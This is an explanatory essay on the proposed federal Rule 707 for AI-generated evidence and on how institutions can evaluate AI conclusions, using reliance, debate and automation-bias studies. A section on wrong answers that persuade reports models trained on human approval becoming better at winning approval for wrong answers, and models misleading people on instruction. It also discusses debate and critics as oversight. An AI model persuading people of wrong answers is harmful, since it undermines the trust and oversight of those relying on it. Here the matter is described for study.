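Reading code and testing a program reveal different errors. A validation study measures how often the program is wrong overall but can miss a fault that appears only with unusual samples. A programmer can find that fault by reading the code but cannot determine the overall error rate from the code alone. Code is less informative for a system that learns from examples, because most of its behaviour depends on numbers set during training. A defendant challenging such a system would usually gain more from permission to run it on test cases he chooses than from access to its code.

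### The gap that Rule 707 is meant to fill

Puloka's video editor, the damages expert in *Weber* and TrueAllele's creator all had to satisfy a test for expert evidence. The federal evidence committee worries that a party could avoid that test by calling no expert. Under another federal rule, a party can authenticate computer output with a written certificate instead of a live witness. The certificate helps show that the output came from the system, but not that it is correct.

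According to the committee, the rule against hearsay offers little help. It generally stops a witness from repeating what another person said out of court, so that the other side can question that person directly, but nobody can cross-examine a program. The committee also decided against changing Rule 702, which covers all kinds of experts and which it had just amended in 2023. In May 2025, Furman recommended publishing a new Rule 707 instead.

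The draft published that August required "machine-generated" evidence to meet the requirements of Rule 702 if a party offered it without an expert and it would have been expert testimony had a person given it. The draft exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments."

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reports that it held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments on the draft rule. Furman reports that of the 59 comments received by the February deadline, 3 supported the draft as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. One hearing drew the most extensive opposition so far, though the criticism seemed constructive, according to Law360's *Attacks Haven't Killed Judiciary's AI Rule, May Strengthen It*.

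Many critics objected to the phrase "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, it covers a computer printout. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, also found the rule too broad. Others complained that nobody could tell which instruments counted as simple.

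### The May 2026 redraft, clause by clause

The redraft applies to "artificial intelligence" and drops the exception for simple instruments. The detective's search shows what each of the redraft's five clauses would do.

Clause (a) copies the four requirements of Rule 702 into the new rule, so the prosecutor would have to show that the detective's match meets them. The text omits Rule 702's "more likely than not" standard, but the draft note includes it, and the pending amendment to Rule 104(a) would supply it.

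According to the note, judges should normally consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether its records allow someone to reproduce or audit the result. They should also consider whether independent evaluators have had access to the system and tested it, and whether the opponent has received the kind of information that a human expert would have to disclose.

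Validation in similar circumstances matters because a program can work well for one purpose and badly for another, which the note calls "function creep". Suppose that a program wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. At a border post that compares each traveller with one passport photograph, it will seldom confuse an impostor with the passport's owner. If the detective runs the same program against a database of ten million faces, it will return on average

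10,000,000 × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) = 10

wrong candidates. The program and its error rate are the same, but a match now means much less.

Clause (b) ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The detective could not explain this, so the prosecutor would need someone who understood the program. Andrea Roth, a law professor who has advised the committee, reads the clause as letting the expert explain the system in an affidavit. In exceptional circumstances, the judge may instead accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

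The note also covers systems whose reasoning nobody can explain. In most cases, the judge should find that the proponent has not shown that the method is reliable. But the proponent can still succeed if an expert describes how the developers trained the system and validation studies show that it seldom errs. This seems sensible, because a low error rate in realistic tests is direct evidence that the system works, while a convincing explanation can still be wrong.

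Under clause (c), the evidence is admissible only if the proponent gives the other side reasonable notice and a fair opportunity to respond. The defence would need time to find an expert and ask for test data. Roth suggested an exception for good cause, because a party may not know before trial that it will need such evidence.

Clause (d) exempts facts that a court may judicially notice because nobody can reasonably dispute them. Judges already accept distances from Google Maps on this basis. The Justice Department thinks judicial notice is too subjective to reliably exempt accepted technologies. Roth expects courts to agree over time on which technologies qualify.

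Clause (e) takes its definition of AI from a 2020 federal law, which covers any machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" that influence real or virtual environments. Facial recognition surely fits, but arguably so does a spreadsheet that estimates a car's speed from a skid mark, so the new term may still be too broad, which was the problem with the old draft. The Justice Department uses a different definition in its own work.

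The task the software performed is a better guide to whether its output should be treated as expert evidence than the type of software. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool that investigators use to copy the contents of phones. A plain copy of someone's messages may need no expert, but an AI tool that infers from those messages who ran a conspiracy performs a task that would otherwise require an expert. Clause (a) already makes roughly this distinction, because it covers only output that would be expert testimony if a person gave it.

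### The arguments over adopting it

Supporters want a rule soon because they think the problem already exists. Owens told the committee that federal defenders are seeing AI evidence in their cases, and the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association agreed that it is reaching courts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the original proposal because, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, AI output often functions like expert testimony. Rulemaking is also slow, and Bloomberg Law calculated in May, in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), that no version could take effect for more than three years.

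The Justice Department would prefer no rule. It told the committee that parties were not yet offering AI conclusions without experts, and that judges can already require an expert under their general power to control how lawyers present evidence. Waiting would give the committee real cases to learn from, and a definition written in 2026 might be out of date by the time it took effect.

Both sides have an interest in the answer, since prosecutors would often offer this evidence and defenders would often face it. The lack of reported rulings is a weak reason to wait. Defence lawyers seldom challenged hair comparison either, and a lawyer who does not know that software produced a conclusion has no reason to object to it. A judge can already ask for an expert, as the department says, but has no instruction to do so, and Rule 702 was amended in 2023 because many judges had not applied even the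 requirements it spelled out.

Some commenters would always require an expert for AI evidence. The committee considered two versions, one requiring an expert only to persuade the judge and the other also requiring one before the jury, which would give the opponent someone to cross-examine. The Washington Legal Foundation warned in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the original draft of the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Other critics feared that parties would learn from the draft how to get AI output admitted without an expert.

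An expert who presents AI evidence is a safeguard only if she understands the system. The damages expert in *Weber* was available for questioning but could not say how Copilot had reached its figures. A witness who merely reads out a program's conclusion resembles the substitute analyst in *Smith v. Arizona*, who had nothing to add to his absent colleague's notes. Requiring an expert would also burden poor litigants most. A defendant might lose a reliable AI analysis in his favour because he could not pay someone to present it.

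Other commenters would accept validation tests alone. If a program has given the right answer in thousands of realistic trials, an expert who explains its design may add little, and some future systems might be able to demonstrate their own reliability. This position draws support from the experiments on jurors, who use test results better than descriptions of procedure. Its weakness is that a test can look better than it is. If a developer reports no errors in 100 trials, the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with that result is the one that solves

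(1 − error rate)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05,

or about 3 per cent. A developer may also have chosen easy cases, or changed the program since the test. Someone has to notice such things, and it will usually be an expert.

The committee preferred the middle option in clause (b), which requires an expert unless other proof is convincing. That rule is reasonable for the judge's decision, but it leaves a gap at trial, because a prosecutor could call an expert at the pre-trial hearing, get the system's output admitted and then show it to the jury without the expert. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asks whether anyone could meaningfully test such evidence with no expert to cross-examine. The draft note acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that the opponent could present contrary data, their own expert or inconsistent answers from the same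 system, and that the judge could warn jurors not to assume that a machine's output is reliable.

The experiments on judges' instructions give little reason to rely on that warning. It would be more useful to tell jurors how often the program produces false matches in searches like the detective's, and the prosecutor would normally need that figure anyway to satisfy clause (a).

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes to keep the expert rules unchanged and extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. In his abstract, reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), he notes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Under his approach, the officer generally could not repeat that answer, just as an officer generally cannot repeat a bystander's statement. AI statements would be excluded by default,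 and courts would use the existing hearsay framework, rather than a new test of reliability, to decide which ones deserve admission. But courts developed that framework for people, whose memory and honesty they understand, and it offers no obvious way to consider an error rate.

### Where the proposal stands

The committee agreed in May to keep studying the redraft, which would need a new round of public comment. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, called the decision a dramatic delay. The committee planned a symposium of technical experts and litigators for its Boston meeting, which PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) lists for 15 October. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about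 burdens on lawyers, the pace of the technology and how to define AI.

Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and expected to have the text ready in November, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

In American federal courts, a lawyer who wants to exclude a detective's testimony about a match made by AI must for now rely on rules written for human witnesses. She can argue that the detective is giving an opinion based on specialised knowledge, which Rule 701 does not allow from a lay witness. The prosecutor can answer that he is only reporting what appeared on the screen, not giving an opinion.

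## What institutions that receive AI explanations can learn

A hospital, government agency or company board that receives an AI's conclusion with a fluent explanation is in much the same position as a juror, but it has no judge to screen the evidence and no lawyers to challenge it unless it assigns people to those roles.

### What a reviewer's approval is worth

Suppose an AI system's conclusions are right 90 per cent of the time, or odds of 9 to 1. A reviewer reads each explanation and accepts or rejects the conclusion. As with Goldman's endorsements, her acceptance multiplies the odds that a conclusion is right, in this case by the share of right conclusions she accepts divided by the share of wrong ones she accepts.

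If the explanations convince her 95 per cent of the time when the conclusion is right and 80 per cent when it is wrong, her acceptance multiplies the odds by about 1.19. The institution can then be about 91 per cent confident in the conclusion, hardly more than before she read anything. Now suppose that somebody challenges each conclusion in front of her, and that she accepts 90 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Her acceptance now triples the odds, and confidence rises to about 96 per cent. For every 1,000 conclusions, the results are:

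| | Right conclusions accepted | Wrong conclusions accepted | Share of accepted conclusions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation alone | 855 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 91.4% |
| Explanation and challenge | 810 of 900 | 30 of 100 | 96.4% |

The challenge stops 50 wrong conclusions but also sets aside 45 right ones. It is worthwhile if acting on a wrong conclusion does more harm than setting aside a right one, and if the challenge requires few resources.

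An explanation that convinced the reviewer every time would leave confidence at exactly 90 per cent, because the institution would learn nothing from her acceptance. The gap between the two acceptance rates is what matters, and a more persuasive explanation can raise both rates without widening it. Researchers who study AI advice call the desired ability "appropriate reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines this as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference, which is close to what jury researchers call sensitisation.

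### Whether explanations widen the gap

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. More recent experiments with chatbots have mostly had the same result. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last column below shows the same calculation for a system that is right 90 per cent of the time.

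| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Confidence in an accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 88.5% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 89.5% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 90.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 90.3% |

The researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so participants often found the wrong answer more plausible. Their agreement could therefore lower confidence below 90 per cent. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link.

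People were also less trusting when an explanation contradicted itself. For example, one wrong answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People still agreed with wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contained such a contradiction, compared with 83 per cent when it was consistent.

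*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result for explained advice. Explanations raised the share of people who followed right advice from 70 to 75 per cent. The share who followed wrong advice rose from 60 to 62 per cent, which was not significant. For a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, those figures would raise the chance that accepted advice is right from 91.3 to 91.5 per cent. Experience with AI may help somewhat. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), written explanations led people without such experience to switch to a wrong suggestion 73 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for people with it.

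The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from a study of radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and scans. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12 percentage points higher than those who worked without AI. They followed its wrong diagnoses about 30 per cent of the time. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, with brief reasons, followed a wrong first choice 63 to 80 per cent of the time.

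The reasoning itself may not have protected the radiologists, because those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation followed wrong diagnoses about as rarely (25 to 31 per cent). GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it worked step by step (80 per cent of cases instead of 75). The advantage of step-by-step explanations remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy. It disappeared when the researchers compared only cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format, though that comparison left out many of the cases where the AI's help made a difference. These radiologists had nearly 14 years of medical experience on average and could compare each step with what they knew, which the institution in this section cannot do.

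Medical training doesn't always protect people either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, each with 20 hours of AI training, worked through six invented cases with access to GPT-4o. When researchers planted serious errors in its suggestions, the physicians' diagnostic reasoning was significantly worse. The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

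The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to about 46 per cent among the most experienced.

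### Wrong answers that persuade

Developers often train language models on human approval, which rewards answers that look right to the person grading them. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed that such training could make people more likely to approve a model's wrong answers without making the model any better at the task. Models can also mislead people when instructed to. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 steered people towards wrong answers more effectively than human persuaders who were paid for success. The models, both now long out of date, lowered people's accuracy by 15 and 17.5 percentage points compared with a control group.

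People may still be persuaded by an AI adviser after seeing it make several mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 students answer hard questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5. For each student, the model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the student learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, it argued against whatever the student had answered. It persuaded 95 per cent of the students whose adviser had always been right, and 61 per cent of those whose adviser had been wrong all four times. About 40 per cent would have switched by chance, because the fifth question was one the students felt unsure about.

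The students adjusted their trust only because they learned the answers. Summarising four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people with feedback followed the consistently right model 67 per cent of the time and the consistently wrong one 21 per cent. People without feedback followed them 38 and 48 per cent of the time. (These rates are lower than in the first experiment, probably because two of the later ones ended with a question that people felt sure about.)

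An agency that asks an AI whether a policy will work may wait years for the result, and even then may not know whether the advice caused it. Its staff could therefore use a bad system for a long time without becoming more sceptical of it.

### AI systems that argue before a judge

One proposed safeguard is debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI. Researchers usually compare it with "consultancy", in which one AI argues for an answer that may be wrong. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who could not see the text the questions were about. They also found that as a lone adviser became more capable, judges agreed with it more often, which made the judges less accurate. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, found little or no benefit from debate when AI judges had all the evidence.

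Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on little-known developments in science and technology. In the debates, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides. The share of people with the right answer rose from 41 to 58 per cent among those who read a debate, and went from 51 to 49 per cent among those who questioned a lone adviser.

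This is encouraging, but 58 per cent is not much better than guessing between two answers. The two groups also started at different levels. The final figures correspond to correct answers from 53 of 92 people after a debate and 39 of 80 after consultancy. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four, so the rise within the debate group is better evidence than the comparison between the groups. Combining several people's votes after a debate, weighted by confidence, brought accuracy to 65 per cent.

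Seeing both sides helped less in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), which asked 192 people about medicine, law and the grammar of an invented language. Participants knew that the AI was usually right. They were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 71 per cent after consulting the AI, which was right 75 per cent of the time, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Reading the AI's arguments for both answers beforehand did not significantly improve accuracy overall. It helped when the AI was wrong, but it also made people less willing to follow the AI in general, which looks partly like blanket scepticism. An institution should therefore compare any review procedure with simply accepting the AI's conclusions, since a review that looks careful can make decisions worse.

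A critic who is free to agree may be more useful than an advocate who has to oppose. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI solved a programming or logic problem, another copy of the same model critiqued the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the judge accepted wrong solutions less often than under consultancy, which has no critic. The reduction was 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected hardly any more correct solutions.

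The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. It was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked less of the work itself once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Where the critic did help, nearly all the benefit came from its opening statement, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing. On the programming problems, a second AI that only defended its own solution did not close the gap either.

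### Which court tools transfer

Courts require the party that offers an expert opinion to show that it is reliable, and an institution can require the same of anyone who wants it to act on an AI's conclusion. The draft of Rule 707 would apply this requirement to AI conclusions in court. But when a civil claim fails for lack of proof, the defendant wins, whereas a hospital that does nothing may harm its patient. The hospital should therefore require proof for using the AI's conclusion, not for treating the patient. If nobody can show that the system is reliable for this kind of patient, the doctors should decide as they would have without it. This lesson is inferred from court practice, since none of these experiments tested a burden of proof.

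The case for demanding error rates is stronger. Jurors make better use of test results than of descriptions of method, and Jones and colleagues show that people adjust their trust in an AI when they learn how often it was right. But the test cases must resemble the decision at hand. In the mammography experiment, ten correct suggestions gave readers good reason to trust the system, but nothing in those cases indicated that it would later make errors.

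Somebody other than the developer should also measure the rate, or at least repeat the measurement. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed the hallucination rates listed on the launch page for its model Astra within a few hours, from 4.2 to 2 per cent for Astra and from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent for the previous model. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate. The later figures may well be more accurate, but a customer relying on the page that afternoon could not have known which to believe.

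An institution should also ask for the prompts and for every run, including those that the proponent discarded. The 3M trial showed how much a prompt can reveal about the answer its author wanted. Discarded runs matter for a statistical reason. Suppose that a system gives a certain wrong answer in 20 per cent of runs. Someone who wants that answer and runs the system ten times will get it at least once with probability

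1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89 per cent.

The explanation attached to that run may look as good as any other, but a reviewer who sees all ten runs will notice that most disagree with it. The arithmetic is certain, but the claim that disclosure helps reviewers is another inference.

Researchers have partly tested questions about method, with mixed results. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer even though the AI had first chosen the wrong one. In 40 of them, the person had drawn out a contradiction, pieced the answer together by probing from several directions, or both. But Carro and colleagues found no improvement when they let people question a lone adviser, perhaps because an AI arguing for a wrong answer also supplies the replies. A question is more useful when the answer leads to something the reviewer can check elsewhere, such as a source, a measurement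 or a calculation.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out the mathematics of such checks. In its example, an organiser wants to know whether an AI's conference schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule breaks at least one of J requirements, checking one at random will expose a problem with probability at least 1/J, however persuasive the AI is. More checks catch more errors, but each also gives a tired reviewer another chance to reject a correct schedule by mistake. The paper proves limits on both kinds of error, given how reliably a person carries out each check. The researchers have not yet tested the method on people.

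The independently built challenger has the most direct support, from the experiments with critics and debates, although most of the judges were AI systems. These results suggest using a challenger that is better than the reviewer at finding errors, letting it agree, and requiring the reviewer to verify its objections. There is less evidence for using a different company's model, and it comes from panels of AI judges.

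The idea of using a neutral assessor, the counterpart of a court-appointed expert, is again an inference. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives a reason for caution about giving this job to another AI. Baig and colleagues asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, while other researchers would agree an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do very well on many other tests, scored close to chance.

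With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the benchmark also records only which ones researchers preferred. Still, a model's skill at tasks with checkable answers is weak evidence that it can judge a plan nobody can check yet.

### A decision about a bridge

Suppose a county has barred lorries from an old riveted bridge because of cracks in a steel girder. A contractor asks the county to lift the ban and submits an AI's conclusion that the cracks have stopped growing, with eight clear pages of explanation based on photographs from several years. The county's staff are not structural engineers.

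The contractor carries the burden, so the ban stays until he shows that the conclusion is reliable. He produces a test on 200 girders whose cracks engineers later measured. The system had rated 152 of the 160 stable girders as stable, and also 6 of the 40 in which cracks were growing. If about 90 per cent of girders like this one are stable, the chance that a "stable" rating is right is

(0.9 × 0.95) ÷ (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.15) = 98.3 per cent.

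The county asks how many of the test bridges were riveted. Only ten of the riveted bridges had growing cracks, and the system missed four of them. Replacing the 15 per cent miss rate with 40 per cent lowers the share of correct "stable" ratings to 95.5 per cent, so about one in 22 would be wrong. Ten bridges are too few for a precise rate, but the county now knows that the overall figure overstates the system's reliability for a bridge like its own.

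The contractor then hands over his logs, which show twelve runs. Nine gave the result that the cracks were stable, and three that they were growing. Those three all used the latest photographs at full resolution. The contractor's prompt had asked for "a report supporting removal of the lorry ban".

The explanation relies on 60 crack lengths that the AI estimated from photographs, so a technician remeasures ten of them, chosen at random. If a quarter of the 60 were badly wrong, all ten would pass only about 4 per cent of the time. But if the conclusion depends on a single wrong length, ten random checks will miss it five times out of six. The county therefore gives the photographs to another company's system and asks whether anything in them contradicts the report. The second system picks out two pictures of a crack that stops short of a rivet in 2023 and reaches past it in 2025. Staff without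 engineering training can compare the pictures, but they cannot tell whether a change in camera angle explains the difference.

Finally, the county pays an engineer with no stake in the outcome to measure that crack with ultrasound, and keeps the ban until she reports.

### Where the analogy fails

The courts' tools depend partly on an expert witness's fear of being prosecuted and losing his career if he lies under oath. An AI system has no career to lose, but the contractor and the developer have reputations and money at stake, so an institution should make a named person answer for each conclusion it receives. The institution also cannot count on its staff to recognise deliberate deception. The students whose adviser was always wrong noticed its many errors, but they thought honest mistakes and instructions to mislead were about equally likely explanations.

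Human experts who trained at different universities may make different mistakes, but copies of one model share their training. If a hundred copies agree, the other ninety-nine may add little evidence to the first, for the reason Goldman gave about followers. Carro and colleagues provide some evidence for this from panels of seven AI judges. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, their accuracy went from 51 to 48 per cent after discussion, which was not a significant change. When the panel mixed models from several companies, accuracy rose from 58 to 64 per cent. In the uniform panels, judges in the minority gave up a right answer about twice as often as a wrong one, and in the mixed panels the reverse was true. The researchers also gave the judges in the mixed panels different personas, so the variety of models may not explain the whole effect.

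In other ways an AI is easier to examine than a person. An institution can test a system on 3,000 cases with known answers, which nobody could ask of a toxicologist. If the system makes no errors, its true error rate on such cases is probably below 0.1 per cent. After only 100 cases without an error, the rate is probably below 3 per cent. The institution could also repeat Murrie's experiment on a single file, telling the system in half the runs that it works for the contractor and in the other half for the county. Any consistent difference between the two sets of answers would measure its bias towards the client. No court can test a human witness this way. The results are useful only while the tested version remains in use, however, and OpenAI has already withdrawn GPT-4.5, the model that Jones and colleagues studied.

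People can verify some AI outputs without trusting their author. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, so a proof that passes is valid regardless of its author. The remaining risk, as Zhang and colleagues point out, is that the formal statement may not match the claim people care about. For the bridge, a proof could establish that a girder with cracks of given lengths will carry a given load under stated assumptions about the steel, but someone would still have to check those assumptions and measure the cracks.
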